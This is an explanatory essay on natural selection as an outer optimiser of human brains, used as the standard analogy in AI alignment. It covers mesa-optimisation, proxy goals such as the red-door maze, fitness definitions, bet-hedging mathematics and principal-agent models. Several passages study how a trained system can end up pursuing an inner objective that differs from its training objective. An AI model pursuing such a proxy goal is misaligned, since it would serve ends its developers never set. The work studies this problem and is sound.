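# Evolution as an outer optimiser of humans: fixed drives, variable goals and general planning

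## Natural selection as an outer optimiser

Natural selection is the process by which inherited traits that help organisms reproduce become more common over generations. It produced nervous systems, and in humans a brain that can imagine a future state of affairs and work out how to bring it about. Human behaviour therefore depends on two processes. Selection shaped the genes, slowly and without foresight, and the brain those genes build learns and plans within a single life. People who work on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what their makers intend, use this pair as their main natural example of one optimisation process producing another that optimises for something different. The example is easy to misstate, mostly because selection looks like goal-seeking even though, unlike the brain, it has no goal in mind.

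### Selection, brains and gradient descent

Selection needs only reproduction, inheritance and variation. Tooby and Cosmides (1992) describe the process in *The Psychological Foundations of Culture*, an essay on how evolution bears on the human mind. Random changes arise in offspring, and most do damage. A few raise a design's average success at reproducing itself, and these spread until they have replaced the alternatives. Chance also spreads some useless changes through a population, but it does not build complicated working organs.

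To illustrate how fast selection can spread a variant, suppose that 1% of a population carries it and that carriers leave 5% more surviving offspring than everyone else. In the simplest model, where offspring copy a single parent, the ratio of carriers to non-carriers grows by 5% a generation, so the variant takes about 190 generations to go from 1% to 99% of the population. For humans, at 25 years a generation, that is nearly 5,000 years.

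A gene can spread through its carrier's own offspring or through the offspring of relatives, who are likely to carry the same gene. Inclusive genetic fitness counts both, with relatives' offspring weighted by relatedness. To a first approximation, natural selection favours inclusive genetic fitness, though biologists and philosophers dispute whether fitness is an "objective" in any serious sense.

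A brain works on a shorter timescale than selection. An organism's genes are fixed at conception, and from then on selection cannot adjust what that organism does on a given afternoon. Its brain can, by changing its connections in response to the results of its actions and by trying out actions in imagination before the body takes them.

Gradient descent, the usual method for training AI systems, is the third process in the comparison. A neural network is a large collection of numbers, its weights, which together turn an input into an output. A loss function scores the output, with lower scores better. The training algorithm works out for each weight whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, and then moves all the weights a little in the direction that lowers it:

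$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \, \nabla L(w)$$

Here *w* is the weights, *L* is the loss and η is the step size. The algorithm repeats this a very large number of times. Selection works through blind variation and differences in who reproduces, without any such calculation. But both processes keep what gives good results, and neither includes a check on the goals of the resulting brain or network.

### The framework of 2019

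Most of the vocabulary for this comparison comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). The paper defines an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system". A system can therefore produce good results without being an optimiser. The paper's example is a bottle cap, which keeps water in the bottle but runs no search; the person who designed it did the searching. Similarly, training tunes image classifiers to make few errors, but most do not search for anything themselves.

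However, a trained network could come to contain a planning procedure that predicts where various plans would lead and picks the one that scores best. There would then be two optimisers. The outer optimiser (their "base optimizer") is the process that selects or adjusts systems by results, using a criterion that programmers write down, called the base objective. The inner optimiser (their "mesa-optimizer", from a Greek word for "below") is a system produced by that process that itself searches. Its inner objective, or "mesa-objective", is whatever criterion it uses to choose between plans, and nobody writes it down.

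Hubinger and colleagues put the relation between the two in a pair of formulas, assuming for simplicity that the inner optimiser plans perfectly:

$$\theta^* = \arg\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\big(O_{\text{base}}(\pi_\theta)\big), \qquad \pi_\theta = \arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\big(O_{\text{mesa}}(\pi \mid \theta)\big)$$

The left-hand formula describes the outer process, which picks the parameters θ whose behaviour, π, scores best on the base objective. The right-hand formula describes the system, which picks its behaviour according to the inner objective. The inner objective does not appear in the left-hand formula and affects selection only through the behaviour it leads to, so two systems with different inner objectives but the same behaviour in training get the same score.

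"Risks from Learned Optimization" illustrates this with a thought experiment, for which no agent was trained. An agent in a maze receives a reward of 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise, and every door in training is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" therefore earn identical scores. The agent is then moved to mazes where the doors are blue and some red objects are not doors. It may reliably go to the blue door, or it may get lost. It may also reliably go to the red objects, in which case it was pursuing a proxy that correlated with the base objective in training. People often confuse these last two failures, but the agent that gets lost can no longer navigate well, while the agent that goes to red objects still navigates well and pursues the wrong goal.

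Why would an outer optimiser produce an inner one in the first place? The paper offers a toy model. Measure search effort in bits, one for each halving of the remaining options. Suppose the environment contains *N* kinds of situation, each of which calls for its own behaviour, and the outer optimiser has *P* bits to spend. It can spend *f*(*x*) of them on giving the system an inner search worth *x* bits, and it spreads the rest over all *N* situations. The effort available in any one situation is then

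$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

Inner search applies in full to every situation, because the system can direct it at whichever one comes up. If each bit of inner search takes, say, ten bits to install, then it is worth installing when there are more than ten kinds of situation. Hubinger and colleagues admit that the model makes many questionable assumptions, but it fits a rough contrast in nature. Plants rely on fairly simple responses that selection has tuned directly, while animals with nervous systems can work out a response suited to the moment, and humans can do so in settings that none of their ancestors ever met.

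In evolution, natural selection is the outer optimiser and inclusive fitness is roughly the base objective. Human brains are inner optimisers, and people generally do not care about the frequency of their alleles (their particular gene variants). A person who decides not to have children may be planning very well for her own goals while having low inclusive fitness.

A footnote in "Risks from Learned Optimization" describes the comparison as "an evocative analogy" and, to some extent, an existence proof, with no expectation that it will survive intense scrutiny. The paper also uses "mesa-optimizer" partly to replace "optimization daemon", an older term that came from discussions of humans and evolution and carried human associations the paper treats as misleading. The comparison is still useful as an existence proof, because if the description of humans is right, a process with no foresight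 has at least once produced a planner that does not share its criterion. One case does not show how often this happens, or whether gradient descent would do the same.

The description of humans as inner optimisers is also awkward, because the definition requires an explicitly represented objective function and it is far from clear that a brain contains one. *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?*, a post on an alignment forum, argues that most human optimisation is implicit, so humans don't meet the standard definition even though they are the standard example. Byrnes (2020), in *Mesa-Optimizers vs "Steered Optimizers"*, preferred a looser definition, which counts a system as an optimiser if it at least sometimes uses foresight to pursue goals, even if those goals are inconsistent and depend on context. Humans clearly meet this definition, but "the inner objective" of a human may then no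 longer refer to any one thing.

### Adaptation-executers

The claim that people do not pursue fitness predates its use in alignment. It began as one side of a dispute among researchers studying human evolution. In the 1970s, the new field of sociobiology explained social behaviour by its effects on the spread of genes. Discover magazine later summarised this view as the theory that the brain is a fitness maximiser. Through the 1980s, some anthropologists tested such hypotheses by asking whether practices such as polyandry or killing in feuds were associated with having more children.

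The anthropologist Donald Symons argued in *Adaptiveness and Adaptation* (1990) that to call a trait an adaptation is to claim that genes for it spread because it did a particular job in past environments. He therefore thought current reproductive success was the wrong thing to measure. The human taste for sugar, for example, is an adaptation whether or not it now helps anyone reproduce. He also cited a report on the Efe, hunter-gatherers of the Ituri Forest, some of whom would walk four and a half hours to a village, work there for two hours and walk back the same day for enough tobacco and cannabis to last twelve hours. Smoking damaged their health and made them miss opportunities to earn food and goods. Anyone who holds that people maximise fitness has to find some hidden benefit here. Symons saw no need to, since nothing in his account implied that smoking should be adaptive.

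He also argued, following earlier work by Cosmides and Tooby, that a general fitness-maximiser could not exist even in principle. A brain whose only rule was to maximise surviving offspring would be like a chess program whose only rule was "win", which does not help it choose a move. This seems right, but it shows only that a fitness-seeking brain would also need a lot of other machinery.

Tooby and Cosmides (1990), in *The Past Explains the Present*, explained why it is easy to conclude, mistakenly, that organisms must want what selection favours. Selection works by feedback, which looks like striving from a distance. Some mechanisms in the brain do strive, in the sense that they regulate behaviour until the world matches some internal representation, so the two levels are easily confused. Two years later, they wrote, in a sentence still quoted today, that individual organisms are "best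 thought of as adaptation-executers rather than as fitness-maximizers". They gave the example of a woman, Susan, salting her eggs. Someone who sees organisms as fitness-maximisers would ask how the salt raises Susan's fitness. Tooby and Cosmides would ask instead what mechanism makes people like salt, and how that mechanism fitted the need for salt and the supply of it in the Pleistocene.

The two descriptions do not compete, because fitness explains why a mechanism exists and the mechanism explains what the organism does. Nothing in Tooby and Cosmides contradicts this. Problems arise when someone uses fitness to predict what people will want in surroundings their ancestors never knew.

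Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, introduced the phrase to the readers who later built alignment theory on it. In his 2007 essay, *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers*, he credits Tooby and Cosmides and adds the example of a screwdriver. The designer of a Phillips-head screwdriver meant it to turn screws, but it will not reshape itself to fit a flat-head screw, because that purpose existed only in the designer's mind. Taste buds likewise still make sugar and fat taste good in places where calories are no longer scarce.

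None of these writers used "executer" to mean a creature that acts by reflex. Symons described the human being as "an active assessor and planner", and *The Psychological Foundations of Culture* allows that some evolved mechanisms probably do seek goals, such as "stay warm" or "protect your infant". So planning may itself be one of the adaptations that people execute. But a planner has to sort new situations into kinds, and Tooby and Cosmides thought that ancestral conditions shaped how people do this.

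### A hungry person goes to the shop

In *Deceptively Aligned Mesa-Optimizers* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022), a popular account of the 2019 paper, Scott Alexander uses the example of getting a slice of cheese to distinguish what natural selection does from what the brain does. Evolution gave him hunger, but he worked out for himself that he should open the fridge.

A woman comes home hungry and finds nothing to eat. Her hunger is a drive, an innate mechanism that makes some states rewarding or aversive. She did not learn to find an empty stomach unpleasant. She wants chicken soup like her grandmother's, which is a learned goal that no gene specifies. She acquired this goal because eating the soup repeatedly triggered a reward, a signal in the brain that strengthens some behaviour and weakens other behaviour. The reward is not by definition the thing she wants. She may never have thought about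 it, and it could have produced this goal without her ever wanting the reward itself.

Then she plans. The shop near her closes at eight, the bus takes ten minutes, and if there is no chicken left, she can try the place by the station. She is using general planning, the capacity to find actions that lead to an outcome, whatever that outcome is, and tomorrow she will use it to renew her passport.

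People can accept all this and still disagree about what the planning is ultimately for. On the fixed-objective reading, the soup and the bus are both means of satisfying one lasting criterion, set by the drives, and every choice she makes serves that criterion as well as she knows how. Symons comes close to this view in a line that Pinker (2025) quotes in his obituary of Symons, *Sage of Sex and Psyche*: "The proximate goal of mental activities always is the attainment of emotional states". On the variable-goal reading, the drives helped to install the wish for soup, but their part may end there. The wish then directs her planning until something changes it. *Some Nuance on Learned Optimisation in the Real World*, another forum post, describes human planning in this way. It describes making plans for particular ends, such as a trip from London to Edinburgh, and reports no global objective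 that runs through the writer's whole life.

Both readings predict the trip to the shop. Suppose that a year later the woman has become a vegetarian and no longer wants the soup. On the fixed-objective reading, her standard is the same and she has found something that scores higher on it, perhaps an easier conscience. On the variable-goal reading, her goal has changed, and the change need not serve a deeper standard. If the fixed-objective reading is correct, selection gave humans an inner objective that one could in principle write down and compare with fitness. If the variable-goal reading is correct, selection gave them a way of acquiring objectives, and the comparison must account for how those objectives form and change over a life.

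## What natural selection selects for

On either reading, comparing human goals with fitness requires a clear account of fitness. It also requires selection to have had an objective, which not everyone who writes about the comparison accepts.

### Fitness and Hamilton's rule

The simplest measure of fitness is the number of offspring an organism leaves in the next generation. Suppose that each pale moth in a sooty wood produces 300 offspring, of which 3 survive to breed, so its fitness is 3. A gene variant that darkens moths hides them better from birds, so 4 of every 300 offspring survive and their fitness is 4. The dark moths come to make up a larger share of the population, but only because the pale moths leave fewer surviving offspring. Their share would shrink in a population where most moths had a fitness of 5.

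This measure leaves out relatives. In 1964 the biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out when a gene can spread by making its carriers help their kin at their own expense. Biologists call the condition Hamilton's rule:

$$rb > c$$

Here *c* is the number of offspring the helper gives up, and *b* is the number of extra offspring the relative has as a result. The relatedness, *r*, is roughly the chance that the relative carries the same gene through a shared ancestor. It is 1/2 for full siblings and 1/8 for first cousins. Suppose a gene leads a woman to spend years helping her sister, so that she has one fewer child herself and her sister raises three more. Then *rb* is 1.5, which is greater than *c*, and the gene spreads. If the gene leads her to give the same help to a first cousin, *rb* is only 0.375 and the gene becomes rarer. The cousin would have to raise more than eight extra children for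 the gene to spread.

Inclusive fitness extends this accounting to everything an organism does. It excludes offspring the organism has only because others helped it, and it counts relatives' offspring only if they exist because of the organism's own behaviour. A woman therefore does not gain inclusive fitness just because her sister has a large family, but a childless woman who helps her relatives enough can have higher inclusive fitness than a mother who does not.

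### Designs and individuals

If one identical twin dies in a landslide at twelve and the other grows up and has six children, the difference is due to luck, not to how either of them is built. Symons therefore follows the biologist Alan Grafen in defining fitness as a property of a design, namely the average number of offspring that animals of that design produce. By this definition, the twins have the same fitness because they have the same genes.

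Counting actual offspring can even make a beneficial trait look harmful. Symons gives the example of fever. If fever helps mammals fight infection, the individuals with the highest fevers may still have fewer offspring than those with no fever, because the ones with no fever were never ill.

The standard example from alignment, a person who decides not to have children, does not show that the human design has low fitness, since many people with much the same genes do have children. Showing that would require the average fitness of many people and an alternative design to compare it with.

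The meaning of "on average" is also unclear, because a design that does well in a cold climate may do badly in a warm one. If the environment keeps changing, so do the traits that selection favours, which makes it less obvious that selection has one objective.

### Sotala's objection

Kaj Sotala, a writer on AI and psychology, argues that "evolution optimised humans for fitness" is misleading shorthand. Most peppered moths in England were once pale. Dark moths spread after factory soot blackened the trees, and pale ones returned when the air became cleaner. On Sotala's account, selection favoured paleness, then darkness, then paleness again. Selection can be said to have favoured fitness throughout, but "fitness" then refers to opposite traits.

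Sotala gives the example of a breeder who likes pale moths. The breeder has 100 moths, and a single gene controls their colour, with the pale variant making up 60% of the copies. All 36 pale moths breed, along with three-quarters of the 48 intermediate ones and half of the 16 dark ones. In the next generation, the pale variant makes up 67.5% of the copies. If each breeding moth contributes 100 sperm or eggs, the pale variant has a fitness of 45 and the dark variant 32.5. The breeder was selecting for pale moths, and the two fitness values measure how strongly the breeding favoured them, so it would be odd to describe the breeder as optimising moths for fitness. Whatever the breeder had chosen would have had the highest fitness, by definition. Sotala thinks nothing important changes when birds do the choosing, since the equations are the same.

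Selection also doesn't always raise the average fitness of a population. Suppose that in a population of bushes that produce a lot of fruit, a few evolve trunks and shade their neighbours, which weaken and die, so trees take over. Once every plant is a tree, they all shade one another, and each has put energy into wood that a bush would have put into fruit, so the trees have fewer offspring than the bushes had. Some bacteria go through a similar cycle. A strain that makes both a toxin and its antidote kills off its competitors. Once only immune bacteria are left, the toxin is a waste of energy and selection favours losing it. The antidote is then a waste too, and once it has gone, a strain that makes both can spread again.

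Sotala concludes that selection favoured many particular traits in humans, such as caring about one's children and, in some circumstances, sexual jealousy. People still seem largely to pursue those things.

### Replies to the objection

In Sotala's example, the causal order differs between the breeder's moths and the wild ones. The breeder's preference for paleness came first, and pale moths reproduced because of it. In the wild, nothing preferred any colour as such. Dark moths became common because they survived to breed, and if the trees had turned green, green moths would have had the advantage. So a single condition, that the trait helps its carriers reproduce, explains all the reversals, while "selection for darkness" explains only one. This explanation seems right, and it gives a reasonable sense in which reproduction, rather than colour, is the criterion.

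Changing conditions are also normal in reinforcement learning, the kind of AI training in which a system tries things and receives a reward based on the results. AlphaGo, for example, learned to play the board game Go partly by playing against versions of itself. Early in such training, a tactic may earn reward because it beats weak opponents, then stop earning it once the opponents learn the defence. The training still has an objective, because it rewards winning throughout. A changing environment therefore doesn't rule out natural selection having an objective either.

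Sotala replies that the bacteria, unlike AlphaGo, resemble a program that is rewarded for winning until it wins consistently, and is then rewarded for losing. But making a toxin corresponds to a tactic, while winning corresponds to leaving more descendants, which selection favoured at every stage of the cycle. He also argues that AlphaGo's rewards push it consistently towards one goal, whereas humans ended up with many motives, some only loosely connected to having children. That may well be true, but it describes what selection produced, and an outer optimiser with a steady criterion can still produce something with many different motives.

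Another reply uses fur length as an example. Animals do better with long fur in cold places and short fur in warm ones, and one could describe this as selection for a single conditional trait, "long fur if cold, short fur if warm". In principle, one could spell out the whole of fitness this way, as an enormous list of what to do in which circumstances. No genome holds such a list, partly because storing and running it would take too many resources, and partly because selection does not maintain the entries for circumstances that never come up. A species that lives in the cold for long enough loses its adaptations to heat. Selection for fitness therefore always amounts to selection for whatever matched fitness in the conditions that actually occurred, as it did for the agent in the maze of red doors. Evolution had no further way to select for fitness "itself".

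Sotala's case is stronger on prediction. He agrees with Tooby and Cosmides that the particular traits selection favoured are a better guide than fitness to what people will want. He also accepts a weak version of the alignment argument, that a behaviour can outlast the conditions that made it spread, but he rejects the inference that the results must be unrecognisably far from what selection favoured. That disagreement depends on how far human behaviour has actually moved, not on how fitness is defined.

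### No reward for sub-goals

If the traits are what people inherit, it is tempting to think that selection rewards them one by one. A programmer can do this, for example by giving a robot some reward for reaching the kitchen and more for making the coffee. Selection has no equivalent. The blogger dynomight, in *Indirect lessons from human alignment*, gives the example of someone who is great at making attractive people laugh but never reproduces. Whatever genes contributed to this talent do not spread, however often the jokes succeed. (The example leaves aside any help the joker gives to relatives.)

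The same is true of worthier aims, such as caring for one's children. Selection favoured such care only as far as it left more copies of the genes responsible for it. If parents in some past environment had left more surviving descendants by having more children and caring a little less for each, selection would have favoured less care per child.

Dynomight at first thought this ruled out judging evolution by how well people pursue sub-goals, but then found a way to keep part of the idea. People reliably avoid rotting smells, for example. Selection produced this aversion without rewarding it for its own sake, so a process that rewarded it directly could presumably have done at least as well. Failure is harder to interpret, since people may be bad at pursuing a sub-goal because it is hard to instil, or because it never made much difference to reproduction. Success is therefore clearer evidence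 than failure, and one has to choose the sub-goals by their importance to ancestral reproduction rather than by what people do now.

### When everyone shares the same risk

Even within one environment, "more offspring on average" is an ambiguous criterion when good or bad luck strikes a whole generation at once. In *The Origin of Behavior*, Brennan and Lo (2011) showed that selection can then favour behaviour that gives each individual fewer expected offspring. Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026) restate this result for copies of an AI agent in *Alignment by Socialization*, but the argument applies equally to animals.

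In a hypothetical bird species, each bird breeds once and then dies. It nests either in the valley or on the hillside. In 80% of generations the weather is dry, and only the valley has enough food for chicks. In the other 20%, a flood destroys every nest in the valley, and only hillside nests succeed. The weather is the same for all the birds, and they cannot predict it. A successful bird leaves *m* offspring and an unsuccessful one leaves none. Each bird inherits a fixed probability, *f*, of nesting in the valley from a single parent. A lineage is all the birds with the same *f*.

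For one bird, the valley is clearly the better bet, with an 80% chance of success. But a lineage that always nests there dies out in the first flood, after five generations on average. Its chance of lasting 100 generations is about one in five billion. A lineage that splits 80/20 survives every kind of weather, although each of its birds succeeds only 68% of the time:

$$0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.68$$

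A lineage that compromises by splitting 90/10 ends up about 85 times smaller than one that splits 80/20 after 100 generations with the usual mix of 80 dry ones and 20 floods, even though each of its birds succeeds 74% of the time. In each dry generation it has nine birds in the right place for every eight in the 80/20 lineage, so it grows by a factor of 1.125 relative to the 80/20 lineage, which compounds to about 12,400 over the 80 dry generations. But in each flood it has half as many birds on the hillside, and twenty halvings reduce its relative size by a factor of about a million.

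The general formula follows from the same multiplication. A lineage grows by a factor of *mf* in a dry generation and *m*(1 − *f*) in a flood. Because these factors multiply, their logarithms add, and over a long period the average of the logarithms settles down to its expected value. If *p* is the probability of a dry generation, the long-run growth rate is

$$I(f) = \log m + p \log f + (1-p)\log(1-f)$$

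This is highest where *p*/*f* equals (1 − *p*)/(1 − *f*), which happens only when *f* = *p*. The best lineage therefore nests in the valley exactly as often as the valley succeeds. Biologists and economists call this probability matching. The growth that any other lineage gives up per generation is

$$p \log\frac{p}{f} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-f}$$

For the 90/10 split this comes to 0.0444. Over 100 generations that adds up to 4.44, and *e* to the power of 4.44 is again about 85. The table gives other splits, assuming two offspring for each successful bird.

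| Probability of nesting in the valley | Chance that one bird succeeds | Typical growth factor per generation | Size after 100 typical generations, relative to the 80% lineage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80% | none: extinct at the first flood | 0 |
| 90% | 74% | 1.16 | about 1/85 |
| 80% | 68% | 1.21 | 1 |
| 70% | 62% | 1.18 | about 1/13 |
| 50% | 50% | 1.00 | about 1/235,000,000 |

The 80/20 lineage is typically larger after 100 generations, but the *expected* size of the 90/10 lineage is about 4,700 times greater, because it grows enormously in rare histories with very few floods. The 90/10 lineage ends up ahead only if there are 14 floods or fewer, which has a probability of about 8%, and over longer periods the chance shrinks towards zero. Expected size therefore ranks the 90/10 lineage first, while the average of the logarithms ranks the 80/20 lineage first, and selection over many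 generations follows the average of the logarithms. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) uses the same model and also notes that hedging can raise long-run growth while lowering expected offspring.

Brennan and Lo give a simpler example of the same effect, without extinction. A population in which everyone has three offspring each generation grows faster than one in which each generation is equally likely to have two offspring each or four each. Both average three, but two generations of three multiply the population by nine, while a generation of two and a generation of four multiply it by eight.

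A valley bird expects four times as many offspring as a hillside bird, but if the population already splits 80/20 between valley and hillside, both expect the same share of the next generation. In a dry generation, the four-fifths of birds in the valley succeed, and each contributes 1.25 times the average share. In a flood, only the fifth on the hillside succeed, and each contributes five times the average. The expected share is therefore 0.8 × 1.25 = 1 for a valley bird and 0.2 × 5 = 1 for a hillside bird. Brennan and Lo call the hillside choice individually suboptimal, which is true of its expected number of offspring but not of its expected share of the next generation.

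The result depends heavily on all the birds sharing the same risk. If each bird had its own weather, luck would even out within every generation, and the lineage that always chose the valley would grow fastest. *Evolutionary Foundation for Heterogeneity in Risk Aversion* (2021) credits the general point to the biologists Lewontin and Cohen, who showed in 1969 that growth follows the ordinary average of offspring when risks are individual and the geometric average (the one based on multiplying) when they are shared. Brennan and colleagues also work out intermediate cases. If the birds share the same weather in half of the generations and each have their own in the rest, the fastest-growing lineage nests in the valley 88% of the time. If they share it in only one generation in ten, the figure is 97%. The result also depends on floods wiping out all of a bird's offspring. If birds caught in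 a flood still leave a tenth of the usual offspring, the fastest-growing lineage nests in the valley 89% of the time, and if they leave a fifth or more, it always nests there.

Human ancestors shared some risks, such as droughts and epidemics. Few of these would have killed everyone who had made a particular choice, so the effect on human behaviour was probably weaker than in the example. The example still shows that selection need not favour whatever gives each individual the most offspring on average. It also complicates the search for a single human inner objective. The birds could all carry the same randomising disposition, but *Evolutionary Foundation for Heterogeneity in Risk Aversion* shows that a population can achieve the same growth if its members differ in how much they dislike shared risks and each follows their own preferences. Selection could then favour a mixture of people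 with different objectives, none of which is the objective of the lineage.

### Gene, individual, lineage or species

Whether it is defensible to say that evolution optimises for fitness depends on whose fitness one means.

Natural selection favours some variants over others within a population, rather than favouring the species as a whole. This can leave the whole population less fertile, as happened when bushes evolved into trees. Selection had no tendency to make the human species numerous, so the present size of the human population is a poor measure of how well selection achieved its objective, although some people count it as a success for evolution.

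For individuals, it is a useful approximation to say that selection tends to favour designs whose carriers have higher inclusive fitness, on average, in the environments where the selection takes place. A particular person may still have low fitness, and the design may do poorly in a new environment. The approximation can also fail when the environment stays the same. In house mice, a male with one copy of a stretch of DNA called the t haplotype passes it to far more than half of his offspring, so it can spread even though males with two copies are sterile. The expected number of offspring is also the wrong average to use when a whole generation shares the same risks.

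In Brennan and Lo's model, a lineage is the set of carriers of one inherited disposition, whether or not they live near each other or cooperate. The model does not imply that animals act for the good of the group, so the hillside birds are not trying to save the valley birds. Saying that selection favours the fastest-growing lineage is therefore close to saying that it favours the gene variant that spreads fastest over many generations.

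The claim holds most generally for genes. Selection favours variants whose effects lead them to leave more copies over time than their rivals. This covers the helpful sister, the t haplotype and the hillside birds, and it is the best candidate for the base objective in the comparison with AI training. "Inclusive genetic fitness" is acceptable shorthand in most cases, as long as nobody takes it to mean that selection aimed to give each person as many descendants as possible.

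## Why selection built drives and not a wish for descendants

Hardly anyone cares how common their gene variants become, although a brain that wanted to spread them and planned how to do so might seem the obvious product of selection.

### What people would refuse

Nate Soares, who writes about AI risk, illustrates the gap with three thought experiments in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*. In the first, parents imagine that their children could continue their lives in silicon, without genomes. Someone who cared only about spreading genes would think this destroyed almost everything of value in the children, and most parents presumably would not. In the second, a person can agree to die now in exchange for an entity, made from the same atoms, that does nothing but spread that person's genes as effectively as possible. A fitness-maximiser could hardly hope for a better offer. In the third,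 a surgeon offers to replace someone's enjoyment of scenery and art with a module that does whatever that enjoyment did for fitness, but better. Soares would refuse, even if the surgeon also kept him just as attractive to mates.

He claims that people love their children and not the genes those children carry. Hamilton's rule suggests a further test of this, because the weight it gives to a relative's children does not depend on whether one is already a parent. But many people find that their concerns change sharply when their first baby arrives, which looks more like a mechanism switching on than a calculation.

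One commenter on *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* objects that answers to hypotheticals cannot show what a mind is optimising. People who said they would give up beauty for more descendants would put off friends and possible partners, so a secret fitness-maximiser would also say no, and might do so even in private because people are imperfect liars. This objection weakens the thought experiments, but the commenter accepts that any realistic theory of human values predicts socially acceptable answers, so the refusals are not evidence for the fitness hypothesis either. What people do when they have a real opportunity to spread their genes would be better evidence.

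As dynomight points out, a person who wanted as many gene copies as possible would give up friends, relationships, parenting and career to donate sperm or eggs to as many people as they could. One Dutch sperm donor may have 1,000 biological children. Donating is a much better option for men than for women, and clinics can limit how often they use a donor, but most men who could donate never look into it. A man with this goal but limited intelligence might not think of sperm donation, but he would act on the idea as soon as someone mentioned it. He could also donate in secret and tell his friends he cared about other things. So the behaviour of most men is hard to reconcile with a hidden wish for descendants.

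### The same behaviour from different goals

The formulas of Hubinger and colleagues help explain why selection could leave this gap. An inner objective affects selection only through behaviour, so a gene variant that makes people want descendants has no selective advantage from the wish itself.

Hubinger and colleagues describe a button that turns on a lamp after ten seconds. Nothing else turns the lamp on, and training rewards having it lit. An agent that wants light and an agent that wants to press the button will both press it as often as they can. A process that selects only on behaviour cannot distinguish the two agents, even though the ten-second delay shows in principle that the reward comes from the lamp. Similarly, without contraception, someone who wanted sex and someone who wanted to conceive would often have done much the same thing.

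Selection can favour a creature that wants food and safety over one that wants descendants only if the two behave differently. The formulas assume that the inner optimiser plans perfectly, but real brains have limited time to think and limited knowledge, and their genes can specify only so much in advance. Under those limits, the creature that wants descendants will behave differently and often leave fewer of them.

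### Stubbed toes and genomes

Hubinger and colleagues imagine a child in a world where people care directly about spreading their genes. To learn not to stub its toe, the child would have to work out that stubbing it slightly lowers its chance of reproducing twenty years later. An ordinary child learns because stubbing a toe hurts. Selection has already made such injuries painful, so the child only has to work out how to avoid them.

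Symons's chess program, whose only rule was "win", had the same difficulty. Robson (2001), in *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior*, compares human preferences with the solution used in the chess computer Deep Blue. Deep Blue could not follow every line of play to the end of the game, so it looked a limited number of moves ahead and scored the resulting positions, based on the pieces left and a summary of their arrangement. A programmer could weight each feature by measuring how much it contributed to winning across many complete games. In this comparison, hunger and pain are like the scores. They reflect the outcomes of many past lives, and the brain applies them when it cannot foresee what will happen.

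Robson also explains why scores might be better than fixed responses. Suppose an animal may have to choose between any two of 100 foods. A complete list of instructions would need an entry for each of the 4,950 possible pairs, but a scoring system would need only 100 scores and a way to compare them.

A proxy saves this effort only if its link to reproduction is fairly stable. The link can be imperfect, because a brain that spends less time working out what is worth having has more time to work out how to get it. Hubinger and colleagues expect the saving to be larger in more complex environments, which also offer more possible proxies.

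They also argue from the order in which abilities appear. A brain that pursues food has to predict which actions lead to food. A brain that pursues descendants through food has to predict this and also know how food affects reproduction, knowledge that is useless until it can find food. A process that works by small improvements will therefore tend to produce the food-seeker first. It might later produce the descendant-seeker, but if the food-seeker is already good at finding food, the change may bring little gain.

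Their other main argument is that making humans care about food and injury takes much shorter genetic instructions than making them care about genetic fitness. Food and injury directly affect the senses. Early humans could not see DNA, and nothing in their experience showed how their actions affected its spread. To care about genetic fitness, they would have needed an inborn model of genes and of everything that influences their transmission, and the genome would have had to specify all of it.

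The encoding argument is weaker than it first appears, because wanting descendants does not require knowing about DNA. Our ancestors knew what grandchildren were, and wanting as many surviving grandchildren as possible would have been a good substitute for wanting to spread genes. But each person has to learn the concept "grandchild", and the genome would need some way to attach a strong desire to that concept before the person had learned it. Planning for grandchildren also takes a lot of thought about distant events. These difficulties may be enough to explain why the wish is weak, though nobody has measured how many extra genes or how much extra thought a stronger wish would have required.

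### Too few children to learn from

A person who started out wanting descendants would probably struggle to learn from experience how to get them, because one life contains very little evidence about what works.

Suppose that a certain food raises a child's chance of survival from 50% to 52%. By the usual standards of statistics, a study should have at most a 5% chance of finding an effect where there is none, and an 80% chance of finding a real effect of this size. The number of children needed in each group is then

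$$n \approx (1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times \frac{0.50 \times 0.50 + 0.52 \times 0.48}{0.02^2} \approx 9{,}800$$

That means about 9,800 children who eat the food and 9,800 who don't. A mother of ten who gives the food to five of them will see more survivors among those five than among the other five about 40% of the time, fewer about 35% of the time, and equal numbers otherwise. She also has to wait years for this nearly worthless result, and by then she has probably finished having children.

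Yet selection can act on the same effect. Suppose a gene variant gives people a taste for the food, so its carriers eat it and raise 4% more surviving children than everyone else. In the simple model used earlier for a 5% advantage, this variant spreads from 1% to 99% of the population in about 235 generations, without any individual having to notice that the food helps. Robson describes the result as replacing one individual's experience with that of a large number of individuals.

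The argument applies best to small or delayed effects. If everyone who eats a plant dies the same evening, people can learn that it is deadly without a sample of 19,600 children. People can also learn from their neighbours and from tradition, although a 2% difference would be hard to spot among all the other differences between families.

Feedback from food comes much faster. Robson cites a 1978 experiment in which great tits chose repeatedly between two options with unknown chances of success. The birds gave up some immediate rewards to find out which option was better, and came within 5% of the highest average reward any strategy could have achieved.

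Robson's own model has the same structure, known as a two-armed bandit. An individual chooses many times between two options without knowing how much food each tends to provide. The amount of food determines how quickly offspring arrive. If the individual values each amount of food by the average number of offspring it produces, a simple rule of thumb is enough to maximise expected offspring. Robson (2001) shows in *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?* that this rule requires no beliefs about probabilities. He also proves the converse, that any rule that works for every possible pair of options must involve choosing as if one had exactly these values. An individual that instead counted its own offspring would sometimes settle on the wrong option, because it has so few.

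### Evolution as an employer

Robson describes the relation between evolution and the individual as a principal-agent problem. In economics, a principal, such as an employer, sets the incentives of an agent, who often knows things the principal doesn't. In this analogy, nature is the principal and the individual is the agent. Nature could in theory prescribe each action, but if it cannot foresee every situation, it may do better to give the agent preferences and let the agent choose.

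The abstract of an SFU economics talk, *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, gives a simple version of this idea. A long evolutionary history has established that food is good for reproduction, but only the individual knows where today's food is. The individual can make the best possible choice if evolutionary history shapes what it wants and its own knowledge of where food is shapes what it does.

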